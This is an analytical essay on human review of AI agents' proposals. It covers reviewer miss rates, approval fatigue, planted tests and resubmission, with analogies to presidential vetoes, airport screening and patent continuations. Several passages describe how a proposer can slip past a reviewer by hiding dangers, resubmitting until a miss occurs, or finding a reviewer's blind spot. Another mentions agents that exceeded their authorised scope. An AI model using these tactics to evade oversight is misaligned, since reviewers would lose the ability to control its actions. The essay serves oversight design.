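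Philip Pettit's idea of virtual control applies similar reasoning to motives. Economists often explain behaviour by self-interest, although in daily life people mostly think about things like loyalty, fairness and friendship. Pettit (2000) argues in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* that an explanation can show why a pattern of behaviour is resilient without showing how it arose. Self-interest can stay in the background while people's habits serve their interests well enough, and take over if those habits stop doing so. Tieffenbach (2016) finds the idea helpful but doubts that it reconciles the economist's picture of the mind with the ordinary one.

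Applied to a veto, the argument is that control depends on what would happen if things went wrong. The reviewer would refuse a disaster if the machine proposed one, and so has control now, even if there has never been anything to refuse.

This supports a narrower kind of control than the driver's. Frankfurt's driver could steer the car somewhere else, but a reviewer can only stop a proposal, as the instructor can only brake.

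### Standby and anticipation

A veto that is never used can work in two ways. In standby, the reviewer is ready to refuse a bad proposal, but none arrives. In anticipation, the proposer predicts that the reviewer would refuse bad proposals, so it doesn't make them.

In the running example, if the machine proposes no disasters during a run, a perfect reviewer on standby changes nothing, because the same proposals would have gone ahead anyway. But nobody could have known in advance that there would be no disasters to veto, so the veto still had its full value before the run compared with running the machine unreviewed, just as fire insurance is worth having in a year without a fire. If the machine could never propose a disaster, the veto would have no value even before the run.

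Suppose the machine can recognise disasters and doesn't mind causing them, but replaces each one with an ordinary proposal because it expects a refusal. Again the reviewer refuses nothing, but without the veto the machine would propose disasters. The single-offer model works the same way, since the school board asks for less than it wants and the voters never have to refuse.

The American presidential veto provides some evidence of anticipation. A president can veto a bill that Congress has passed, although two-thirds of both chambers can override the veto. *Models of Veto Bargaining*, a chapter of the political scientist Charles Cameron's book *Veto Bargaining* (2000), treats the veto as a capacity that can matter even when a president doesn't use it. Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* counts 434 vetoes from 1945 to 1992, about 2 percent of the bills Congress passed. For very important bills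 under divided government, when the president's opponents control Congress, the rate was as high as 20 percent.

According to adambrown.info's *Cameron*, a summary of the book, Congress made some concession in 80 percent of the vetoed bills that it passed again. Cameron detected these concessions partly from how members voted. The existing law is the same for both versions of a bill, so if the dividing line between yes and no votes moves towards the president's position, the content of the bill has presumably moved that way too. Cameron also found that concessions were common after only a threat of a veto, which is closer to pure anticipation.

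It is much harder to measure how far Congress adjusts bills before anyone makes a threat. Cameron points out that every president has had the veto, so there are none without it to compare. We could compare bills under friendly and hostile presidents, but attributing the whole difference to the veto would exaggerate its effect, because a friendly president also influences bills by drafting proposals for Congress. We have good evidence that Congress anticipates vetoes, but no reliable estimate of how much this changes bills.

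The number of vetoes is a poor measure of a president's control over legislation. Grover Cleveland issued 304 in his first term, but most blocked veterans' benefits for individuals who didn't qualify. Gerald Ford relied heavily on vetoes because he faced huge opposing majorities and had few other ways to influence Congress. Congress sometimes sends the president a popular bill shortly before an election because it wants him to veto it and look bad. A low number is just as ambiguous, since Congress may be giving way to the president or may have agreed with him all along.

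Anticipation also depends on what the proposer believes. Cameron describes work by Nolan McCarty on why vetoes are rarer early in a presidential term. A new president has a lot to gain from a reputation for toughness, so Congress avoids sending him bills he would veto. Similarly, a reviewer who has stopped reading proposals could still keep a machine in check as long as it expected refusals, while a vigilant reviewer would get no such benefit if the machine expected everything to be approved. A machine can avoid refusals by making its proposals safer, but also by making their dangers harder to see.

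### Telling a vigilant reviewer from a rubber stamp

The argument for control holds only if the reviewer would refuse a disaster, and a record without refusals can't establish that. Suppose we think a reviewer in the running example is equally likely to be perfect or to approve everything unread. After 1,000 approvals and no refusals, the chance that the reviewer is perfect falls from 50 percent to about 27 percent, because a perfect reviewer would produce such a record only 37 percent of the time. If the machine never proposes disasters, either kind of reviewer is certain to produce that record, so it is no evidence of which kind we have.

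A better test is to plant bad proposals and see whether the reviewer refuses them, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Airports now do this routinely through threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag itself.

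*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering 1,199,838 planted threats and 728 screeners. The system added a threat image to 2.9 percent of bags, and the screeners knew that it was monitoring them. With about 100 planted threats per screener, the scores had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance.

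That is enough for a first indication, but the researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, for decisions that affect someone's job. As scores rose over the four years, it became harder to tell screeners apart. By the last six months, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 planted threats per screener, more than anyone had seen. Anthropic's test used only one dangerous command per person, so it measured the group well but gave little information about any individual.

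The researchers also compared these scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79 percent of the items on average. The odds of finding a real item were almost 50 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's planted-threat score, which is equivalent to finding about 85 percent of items rather than 79 percent. Planted-threat scores therefore help predict how well screeners find real items, but they overstate it, because screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of real items. An earlier study had found that about a third of the planted images looked artificial.

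Planted tests can also show when a reviewer's attention fails. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of working checkpoints in which, under a heavy workload, detection of planted threats began to fall after ten minutes.

If disasters were planted in the running example at the airport's rate, a reviewer would face 100 of them in about 3,400 proposals. It would take about 100,000 proposals to produce 100 real disasters, and each disaster the reviewer missed would do real harm. The tester would also need to check how often the reviewer refused good proposals, because someone who refused at random would catch some of the planted disasters. Buser and colleagues couldn't check this, because their data didn't separate false alarms from bags that broke other rules, such as limits on liquids.

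Even a high score leaves some doubt. The test includes only dangers that somebody thought to plant, and a screener risks very little by pressing a button. A reviewer who can spot a flaw in a plan may still approve it if the employer badly wants the plan to go ahead.

### Whether standing by is acting

A sceptic could accept that the reviewer would refuse a disaster but deny that this readiness is an exercise of agency. Many philosophers hold that a movement is an action only if the right mental states cause it. The coasting driver's readiness to brake doesn't cause the car to roll, so on this view it can't by itself make the coasting an action. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that we should give up such causal theories and start from the intuition that control identifies agency.

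An earlier example of Frankfurt's, from 1969, shows why someone can have control over an action without being its agent. Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to make him do it, but Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt argued that Jones is responsible, even though Black would have prevented him from doing anything else. Black is standing by, like the coasting driver. If being ready to intervene made an action one's own, Jones's action would seem to be Black's too.

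More plausibly, Black controls whether the act happens, while Jones performs it. Similarly, a reviewer on standby may control whether a disaster happens, even though the machine's actions are not the reviewer's own. Reading a proposal and deciding to let it through is an action, however, and a reviewer who approves without reading isn't ready to intervene in Frankfurt's sense.

### Unused power over other people

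If an unused veto can control a machine, it can also give its holder power over the people affected by the machine's proposals. Pettit is best known for defending the republican theory of freedom, which holds that people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if that power is never used. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defends this idea of domination against criticism from the philosopher Niko Kolodny.

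Suppose a hospital's software proposes treatments and a manager can refuse any of them without giving a reason. Even if the manager has approved every treatment so far, each patient depends on the manager's goodwill. On the republican view, this can be domination, because what matters is whether the people subject to a power can control it. If you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and ask them to make you wait a day for it, they restrict your choices, but only on your terms. The hospital could similarly keep the veto but give patients some control over it, through a right to reasons and an effective appeal.

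Others deny that an unused power takes away anyone's freedom. Moen describes the "pure negative" view, on which you are free to do something as long as nobody prevents you. The philosopher Gerald Gaus challenged the republican view with the example of a former Soviet general who still controls a secret nuclear missile. The general could launch it at any time, but it seems odd to say that this makes everyone within range unfree.

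Another critic, Thomas Simpson, argued that the republican remedy is self-defeating because, if the people control the state to stop it from dominating them, the people as a group have dominating control over each individual. Lovett and Pettit reject this criticism in *Preserving Republican Freedom*.

We can judge the manager's veto without settling this dispute, because someone can believe that the manager controls which treatments go ahead and still deny that the patients are less free. But a hospital can't consistently claim that the unused veto keeps the software under control and also tell patients that the veto gives the manager no power because nobody has used it.

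### Measuring more than the record

Any measure based only on observed choices depends on which proposals the machine makes. If it proposes no disasters, a perfect reviewer's answers carry zero bits. If planted disasters then make up 2.9 percent of the proposals, the same reviewer's answers carry about 0.19 bits each.

Information theory offers a partial solution in channel capacity, which is the most information a channel could carry on average, whatever mix of inputs it usually receives. If we treat the reviewer as a channel that turns good and disastrous proposals into approvals and refusals, a perfect reviewer has a capacity of 1 bit per answer, even if no disaster ever arrives. A reviewer who misses 20 percent of disasters and makes no false rejections has a capacity of about 0.62 bits. A reviewer who approves everything or decides by tossing a coin has a capacity of zero.

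Capacity therefore measures the reviewer's ability to tell bad proposals from good ones, which planted tests can estimate. It doesn't account for the stakes or show whether the machine changes its proposals because it expects refusals. Finding that out would require comparing what the machine proposes with and without a veto. Nobody can do this with American presidents, but a developer could give two copies of a machine the same tasks in a test environment and tell only one that a person will review its proposals. If the unreviewed copy proposed more disasters, that would be evidence that the other copy was anticipating refusals, provided the machine couldn't tell it was in a test.

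## What a reviewer must see, and in time, to catch a rare disaster

In the running example, a reviewer who approves everything unread makes the right decision 99.9 percent of the time but never stops a disaster. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a veto, whose value depends mainly on the miss rate.

To stop a disaster, a reviewer has to receive the proposal, have time to judge it and recognise the danger. The success rates for these three steps multiply. Suppose 80 percent of disastrous proposals reach the reviewer, who has time to judge 80 percent of those and recognises the danger in 80 percent of the ones they judge. The reviewer then stops only 51 percent of disasters, barely more than the half needed to make the machine worth running.

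### Proposals that never reach the reviewer

Reviewers may never see a dangerous proposal if they have approved a whole class of proposals in advance. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of Claude Code's active command-line users have a rule that lets it run any shell command. Another 43 percent have rules for programs such as Python that are nearly as broad, because a user who allows every Python command has approved the contents of every future script.

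*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and people's files and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. Automatic approval featured in 80 of these, and some users had turned it on to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so users lacked the information to judge it. People file reports when something goes wrong, so these figures can't show how often automatic approval causes trouble.

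In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents acted outside their authorised scope. Those incidents are evidence about vetoes only if a person was supposed to approve the agents' actions first.

### Time to judge a proposal

Careful review takes time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an AI agent proposed. People who saw only a short description took a median of 16 seconds to decide. Those who also saw the user's original instructions, the relevant history and the consequence of the action took 33 seconds. At 200 requests a day, review would take about 55 minutes with the short description and nearly two hours with the added information.

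In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with the code the agents wrote.

Asking for approval less often saves time, but people don't like that either. In early interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), seven of eight participants were dissatisfied with the usual practice of confirming only at the end. But one participant said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

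Watching an agent while it works leaves even less time for each decision. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on web pages with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent, largely because they stopped it when it did something unexpected. But eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and the web page, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Air-defence crews can face the same problem when lives are at stake.

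### Why people miss rare targets

Even with unlimited time, people often miss things that rarely appear. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this by varying how often a target appeared in simulated baggage images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

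Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the same thing happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the usual workload of 14 breast radiologists at a large hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 percent, and no radiologist reported noticing the additions. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers.

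Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer. This time they missed only 12 percent of the cancers. Each of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on them. But Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, leading to fewer misses there. The false alarm rate was 27 percent in the laboratory and 20 percent in the clinic. This fits the theory that people report rare targets less readily, though the difference could be due to chance.

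Professional airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, and drivers are less likely to notice rare road hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

The usual explanation is that rarity changes how much evidence people demand before they report a target, rather than how well they can distinguish targets from everything else. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a consistent finding. Demanding more evidence when targets are rare is sensible if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, because an ambiguous shape is then probably harmless. But it is a bad habit for the reviewer in the running example, where missing a disaster is 2,000 times as bad as a false rejection.

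Feedback can strengthen the habit. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, including one on road hazards and another on blood cells, people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they learned whether their answers were right. Most of the time, they learned that they had been right to report nothing. A reviewer of machine proposals gets similar feedback, because approved proposals nearly always turn out well.

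A more recent experiment points to another cause, lapses of attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10 or 50 percent of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to such lapses. If they are right, telling reviewers to be more suspicious won't help much when they aren't paying attention.

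### Attempts to improve detection

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only one helped people detect more rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In that method, people searched for long periods without feedback, interrupted by short bursts in which targets were common and they received feedback. They also raised more false alarms.

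Later researchers have had some success with incentives. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, although a target's frequency still had a stronger effect. Telling people that they have missed targets when they haven't also makes them more willing to report one, but an employer could hardly do this for long without losing its reviewers' trust.

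*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted test cases to a breast-screening task did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. Airports use planted cases to measure their screeners, and the cases might also keep people alert.

*Errors in visual search* suggests that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look has a good chance of finding them. When a target is hard to see, people are more likely to miss it every time. A disaster that looks just like a routine proposal could therefore get past the same reviewer repeatedly.

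### Warnings that doctors override

If people are bad at noticing rare dangers, a machine could point them out. Hospital software does this when it warns a doctor that a prescription may be unsafe, for example because of an allergy. The doctor can override the warning.

Doctors sometimes override more than 90 percent of drug allergy alerts, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Overriding false alerts can become a habit, which leads doctors to overlook alerts that could prevent harm.

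Still, a doctor who overrides most warnings may be right to do so. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a hospital's software produced 39,286 warnings on 374,133 medication orders. Researchers reviewed 382 warnings about drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, and judged only 28, or 7.3 percent, clinically relevant. A doctor with perfect judgement would have overridden nearly 93 percent of this sample. The researchers chose these drugs because they expected the warnings to be less relevant, so the figure for all warnings may differ.

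*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found that doctors in an emergency department overrode 64 percent of 102,887 warnings. They overrode 57 percent of warnings for the most seriously ill patients and 69 percent for the least ill, so they weren't acting purely by reflex. The override rate alone doesn't show how many of these decisions were mistakes.

### Fifty-five false rejections for each disaster

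A reviewer's own refusals are also mostly false alarms when disasters are rare. Suppose the reviewer in the running example catches 90 percent of disasters and wrongly refuses 5 percent of good proposals. On average, 1,000 proposals include one disaster, so the reviewer catches 0.9 disasters and refuses about 50 good proposals (0.05 × 999). That is about 55 false rejections for each disaster caught, so any single refusal has less than a 2 percent chance of stopping a disaster.

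Review still produces a large net gain. Fifty-five false rejections lose about 275 units, while stopping one disaster prevents a loss of 10,000. If we ignore the reviewer's time, the earlier formula for an imperfect reviewer gives a result 8.75 units per proposal better than running the machine unreviewed, and 3.75 units better than switching it off.

But this record would discourage almost anyone. There is a 41 percent chance that none of the first 50 refusals will have stopped a disaster. Each false rejection delays useful work, and somebody will probably complain about it. When the reviewer does stop a disaster, nobody may find out that the proposal was dangerous, because the harm never happens. The reviewer therefore has good reason to become more lenient.

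The table shows how leniency affects a reviewer whose ability to tell good proposals from disasters stays the same. It assumes the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of proposal.

| Good proposals refused | Disasters caught | False rejections per disaster caught | Average result per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 96% | 115 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 90% | 55 | 3.7 |
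| 1% | 73% | 14 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 43% | 2 | −0.7 |

A reviewer who refuses only 0.1 percent of good proposals misses more than half of the disasters, and switching the machine off would be better than relying on this reviewer. Yet the reviewer's record looks excellent, with about two false rejections for each disaster caught. The best possible result comes from refusing about 11 percent of good proposals, more than twice as many as the reviewer whose record already looked bad. An employer who judged reviewers by how often their refusals were justified would therefore reward the wrong ones.

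### How often people approve what AI agents ask to do

Many developers admit that they approve an agent's actions without looking closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and only 47.7 percent believed they read permission requests carefully.

Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven kinds of agent action, from reading passwords and other secrets to using the internet. Of these developers, 64 percent often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was still 61 percent among those who carefully checked most or all of the code that their agents wrote. Checking code can miss harm that an action does outside the code, as when a command deletes data.

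Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make people more careful. Seventy percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm if it failed also reported more unchecked approvals than others for six of the seven kinds of action. These results are self-reported, and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly.

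In one scenario that Hossain and colleagues used to test what people approve, an agent asks to send a file to an auditor. The user has approved the auditor and nothing in the request itself looks wrong, but the file contains detailed invoice data that the user said not to share.

Across all the scenarios, people who saw only a short description approved 55 percent of the forbidden actions. Those who saw a full log of what the agent had done approved 32.5 percent, and those who also saw the consequence spelled out approved 24 percent. The drop from 32.5 to 24 percent could be due to chance. Approval of harmless actions fell only from 92 percent with the short description to 86 percent with the consequence spelled out.

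If we apply these rates to the running example and ignore the cost of people's time, a reviewer with the short description does 0.9 units per proposal worse than someone who switches the machine off, and a reviewer who sees the consequence does 1.9 units better. Both figures are probably too favourable, because half the actions in the experiment were forbidden, so people had plenty of practice at finding them.

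Better displays can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that helped people check an agent's work faster also made them more confident when they wrongly accepted it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often didn't realise their oversight had lapsed, in a preliminary study of 12.

People outside the software industry make similar mistakes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an AI agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 60 percent of the unrequested ones and let through 94 percent of the necessary ones. Anthropic's testers did much worse, but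 each saw only one dangerous command per session. The tasks were also very different, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to rarity.

Yan also asked 35 people to write rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could have banned any of these outright, but in 81 percent of their rules they told the agent to ask each time. When the agent asked to do something they hadn't requested, the rule-writers agreed 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the people who reviewed every action. Some of the rule-writers joined after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable. Despite approving many unrequested actions, participants in both groups reported a high degree of control over the agent.

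## Resubmission after a rejection

The miss rates so far are for a single review, but a proposer can often resubmit a rejected proposal, unchanged or revised. A dangerous proposal then gets through if the reviewer misses the danger even once.

Suppose a reviewer misses a disaster 10 percent of the time and judges each attempt afresh, so that earlier refusals have no effect on later ones. The reviewer then refuses the same disaster k times in a row with probability 0.9^k, so

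chance of approval within k attempts = 1 − 0.9^k

If a reviewer misses a disaster 10 percent of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that it is approved is 10 percent with one attempt, 65 percent with ten and 90 percent with 22. With unlimited attempts, approval is certain and takes ten attempts on average. A better reviewer only delays it. If the miss rate is 1 percent, a disaster has an even chance of approval within 69 attempts, which a machine could make in an afternoon.

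Resubmission also gets good proposals approved after they have been refused. The table uses a reviewer from the last section, who catches 90 percent of disasters and refuses 5 percent of good proposals. It assumes that the machine in the running example resubmits every refused proposal unchanged.

| Attempts allowed | Disasters eventually approved | Good proposals lost | Average result per original proposal |
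|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 3.7 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.25% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.01% | 2.3 |
| 6 | 47% | almost none | 0.3 |
| 10 | 65% | almost none | −1.5 |
| No limit | 100% | none | −5.0 |

A second attempt gains about 0.2 units by recovering nearly all of the good proposals that the reviewer first refused, but it loses 0.9 units by letting through another 9 percent of disasters. From the seventh attempt on, the owner would do better to switch the machine off.

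### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are pure chance. Suppose instead that the reviewer always recognises 90 percent of disasters and never recognises the other 10 percent, perhaps because they involve a program the reviewer doesn't understand. The miss rate on the first attempt is still 10 percent, but retries add nothing, because any disaster the reviewer would miss has already gone through.

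Most reviewers probably fall in between, since people miss obvious dangers almost at random but tend to miss hidden ones repeatedly. If a reviewer always catches half of the disasters and misses each of the others 20 percent of the time, the average miss rate is again 10 percent, but only 45 percent of disasters are approved within ten attempts. When the proposals don't change and the reviewer doesn't tire, such differences in miss rate can only bring the figure below 65 percent, because the disasters that are hard to spot go through early and the reviewer is good at catching the rest.

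A machine might also respond to a refusal by dropping the proposal and offering a new one for the same task. If the new proposal comes from the same pool, it has the usual 1 in 1,000 chance of being a disaster. A machine that keeps drawing until the reviewer approves something will cause a disaster on a given task with probability

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.949) ≈ 1.05 in 10,000

The first number is the chance that a proposal is a disaster and the reviewer misses it, and 0.949 is the chance that it is good and the reviewer approves it. If the machine stopped after one refusal, the probability of a disaster would be 1 in 10,000. Retrying raises it slightly because more tasks end in an approval, while the share of disasters among approved proposals stays the same. The average result improves from 3.7 to 3.9 units per task, so this kind of retrying is worthwhile.

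If the proposer learns from refusals, the risk can grow much faster than the independent formula predicts. Suppose each revision doubles the chance that the reviewer misses the danger, from 10 percent to 20, 40 and then 80. A disastrous proposal then has a 91 percent chance of approval within four attempts, compared with 34 percent if the chance of a miss stayed at 10 percent.

Learning also makes a reviewer's blind spot a serious weakness. Suppose there are 16 ways to describe a dangerous plan, and the reviewer overlooks the danger in only one. A machine that tries them in turn will find that one within 16 attempts, and can then use it to get every later dangerous plan approved on the first attempt. The machine doesn't need to intend any deception, because a process that keeps whatever wording gets approved and discards the rest will find the same description.

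Giving reasons for a refusal can speed this up. If each refusal came with a hint that ruled out half of the remaining descriptions, the machine would need at most five attempts. But reasons also help an honest proposer fix real faults, so withholding them makes the reviewer less useful to that proposer.

### Refusing in the hope of a better offer

A reviewer may refuse an acceptable proposal because the next one might be better. The single-offer model doesn't allow for this. In Ali and colleagues' work on sequential veto bargaining, the proposer makes repeated offers without knowing exactly what the reviewer wants.

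We can fit their simplest example to the school board from earlier. The board wants to raise spending by $10 million, and spending stays where it is until the voters accept a budget. The voters are either modest, with an ideal rise of $4 million, or ambitious, with an ideal of $7.5 million. They know which they are, but the board doesn't. Voters accept any rise up to twice their ideal, so if the board knew their type, it could get $8 million from modest voters and the full $10 million from ambitious ones.

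Ambitious voters would prefer 8 to 10, because 8 is much closer to their ideal. If the board opened with 10 and took a refusal as a sign that the voters were modest, it would next ask for 8. Ambitious voters who didn't mind waiting would therefore refuse 10. The board can't expect to do better than 8 by starting high and coming down, so the voters' private information protects them. The Coase conjecture in economics is a similar argument about prices. A seller who can't resist cutting the price later has trouble charging a high price now, because patient buyers wait.

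But the board can start low, a strategy Ali and colleagues call leapfrogging. It first proposes a rise of just under 5. Modest voters accept, because this is close to their ideal and the board will insist on 10 if they refuse. Ambitious voters refuse, because they would be about as happy with 10 a little later. The board infers from the refusal that the voters are ambitious, so it has no reason to propose less than 10, and they accept 10 because the alternative is no rise.

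If there is an 80 percent chance that the voters are ambitious, the board gets about 9 on average (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10). That is as much as it could get by committing in advance to offer only a choice between 5 and 10. Leapfrogging beats a rise of 8 for everyone if the chance of ambitious voters is above 60 percent. Leapfrogging works because a budget can be too small for some voters. A seller can't do the same, because no buyer thinks a price is too low.

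Ali and colleagues extend the result to reviewers whose ideal could lie anywhere in a range. Under certain conditions, and if both sides are patient, the proposer does almost as well in one equilibrium as it would with full power to commit. There can also be an equilibrium in which the proposer backs down quickly and the reviewer gets close to her ideal, unless that ideal is extreme. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. In some settings, if those expectations are unfavourable to the proposer, it would do better making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

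The reviewers in this model never misjudge a proposal, so the model is more informative about who benefits from good proposals than about whether disastrous ones get approved. It does show that a refusal reveals information even when the reviewer has made no mistake.

### Patents and the final rejection that isn't final

The United States Patent and Trademark Office has records of millions of refusals, none of which stops the applicant from trying again. Lemley and Moore (2003) describe the process in *Ending Abuse of Patent Continuations*. An application ends with a list of claims, which define what the patent would cover. The examiner usually rejects some of them, and the applicant argues or amends. The examiner then either allows the claims or issues a "final rejection". After a final rejection, the applicant can file a continuation, which restarts the examination, possibly with a different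 examiner, and can file another if that one fails.

Lemley and Moore worry that repeated resubmission wears examiners down. At the time, examiners spent an average of 18 hours on each application and earned credit only for their first response and for finally disposing of the case. Since a determined applicant could always come back after a rejection, the surest way to dispose of a case was to allow it. An applicant named Bogese filed eight continuations over nearly eight years, each after a final rejection and without changing any claims. The patent office eventually held the claims unenforceable for unreasonable delay.

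Other applicants used the extra time to learn. Jerome Lemelson rewrote his claims over decades to cover technology that other people had developed since he first applied. In Lemley and Moore's data on more than 2.2 million patents, eight of the ten continuation patents with the longest delays were his, and those eight took from 38 to more than 44 years. Lemelson learned from the market rather than from his examiners, but he could do so only because neither a refusal nor an approval stopped him from filing new claims.

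Many patent applications succeed after an initial rejection. Carley and Hegde, in *What is the Probability of Receiving a U.S. Patent?*, followed 2.15 million applications and found that 55.8 percent became patents without the applicant using continuations to create related applications. Examiners had allowed only 11.4 percent at the first examination, according to Patent Trademark Blog's *What is the utility patent probability of success?*. Seven independent attempts with an 11.4 percent chance each would give a success rate of 57 percent, so we can't tell from the rise alone whether applicants got lucky or improved their applications.

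In a smaller study, which the intellectual property blog IPKat summarises, Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat followed 9,960 applications filed in January 2001. Examiners eventually granted 1,833 applications that they had earlier "finally" rejected. Applicants abandoned 26.5 percent of the applications that received a final rejection, hardly more than the 24.6 percent they abandoned overall.

Crouch reported in *The Real-Time View* (2026) that the allowance rate had dipped to 75 percent. This rate is the share of applications ending in a given month, through either a patent or abandonment, that ended in a patent. It shows how the office is behaving sooner than following each year's filings, which can take two to four years to resolve. The 75 percent figure doesn't show that examiners have become more lenient since Carley and Hegde's study, because the two rates count different things.

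### Whether patent examiners give in

Applicants who ask repeatedly mostly seem to get different claims approved, so these figures are less alarming than they would be if examiners were eventually approving the same bad claims. In the January 2001 group, 85 percent of the patents had amended claims. After a final rejection, 66.1 percent of amended applications became patents, compared with 29 percent of unamended ones. Amendments usually narrow the claims, so many of the 1,833 reversals may show the veto working as it should, with the examiner refusing a claim that was too broad and later approving a narrower one.

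The 29 percent is the closest match to unchanged resubmission, but it isn't a miss rate. Some of those applicants may have persuaded the examiner that the rejection was wrong. Others may have given up without amending anything, which would lower the figure.

A continuation is also weak evidence that an applicant is refusing to accept a rejection. Continuation filings are only weakly linked to rejections, but they jump after the patent office announces that it will allow a patent. Many applicants accept a narrow patent and use a continuation to seek a broader one. Lemley and Moore found that 42.3 percent of patents based on earlier applications belonged to a chain that had produced at least one other patent.

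A request for continued examination, another kind of repeat filing, continues the examination of the same application. Applicants use it almost only when the examiner has rejected everything they asked for. Frakes and Wasserman report in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* that these requests have made up close to three-quarters of repeat filings since 2000. Together, the two kinds of repeat filing grew from 11 percent of all applications in 1980 to 40 percent in 2012.

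Frakes and Wasserman argue that this burden gives the office a reason to approve too many applications, because each refusal may create more work. They tested this on about 4.7 million applications by comparing fields where applicants often refile, such as software, with fields where they seldom do. When the office lacked the resources to keep up, it granted more patents, and the increase was concentrated in the fields with frequent refiling. This is good evidence that the threat of resubmission weakens a veto, although a higher grant rate doesn't show which of the extra patents were mistakes.

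Frakes and Wasserman (2014) looked more directly at quality. When a promotion left examiners with less time for each application, they scrutinised applications less and granted more, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. An office that must rehear cases has less time for each one, so resubmission can raise the miss rate even for first-time proposals.

Lemley and Sampat (2009), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, found that differences between examiners affect whether an applicant gets a patent. A continuation that reaches a new examiner may therefore give the applicant a fresh chance, even if the first examiner would never have changed their mind.

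### Making refusals hold

The simplest remedy is to make every refusal binding. In the running example, this keeps the share of disasters approved at 10 percent but loses the 5 percent of good proposals that the reviewer refuses. For patents, the loss could be much larger. About 70 percent of the January 2001 applications became patents, so the 1,833 that were granted after a final rejection made up roughly a quarter of those patents. A quarter is an upper limit on the loss, because some of those applicants would have amended earlier or appealed if the rejection had been binding.

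Lemley and Moore thought the world would probably be better without continuations, but that abolishing them was likely overkill because only a few applicants seriously abused them. Less than 1 percent of patents took more than nine years. One of their alternatives was to allow each applicant a single continuation, which would still give five or six chances to persuade the examiner. In the running example, five or six independent attempts would get 41 to 47 percent of disasters approved and lose almost no good proposals. A limit that suits patents may be far too loose where one mistake is ruinous.

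They also suggested treating any patent that took six years or more as unreasonably delayed unless its owner had a good explanation, such as an appeal or an error by the office. They estimated that this could call about 50,000 existing patents into question. The patent office itself tried to limit repeat filings in 2007, but applicants challenged the rules in court and it withdrew them in 2009.

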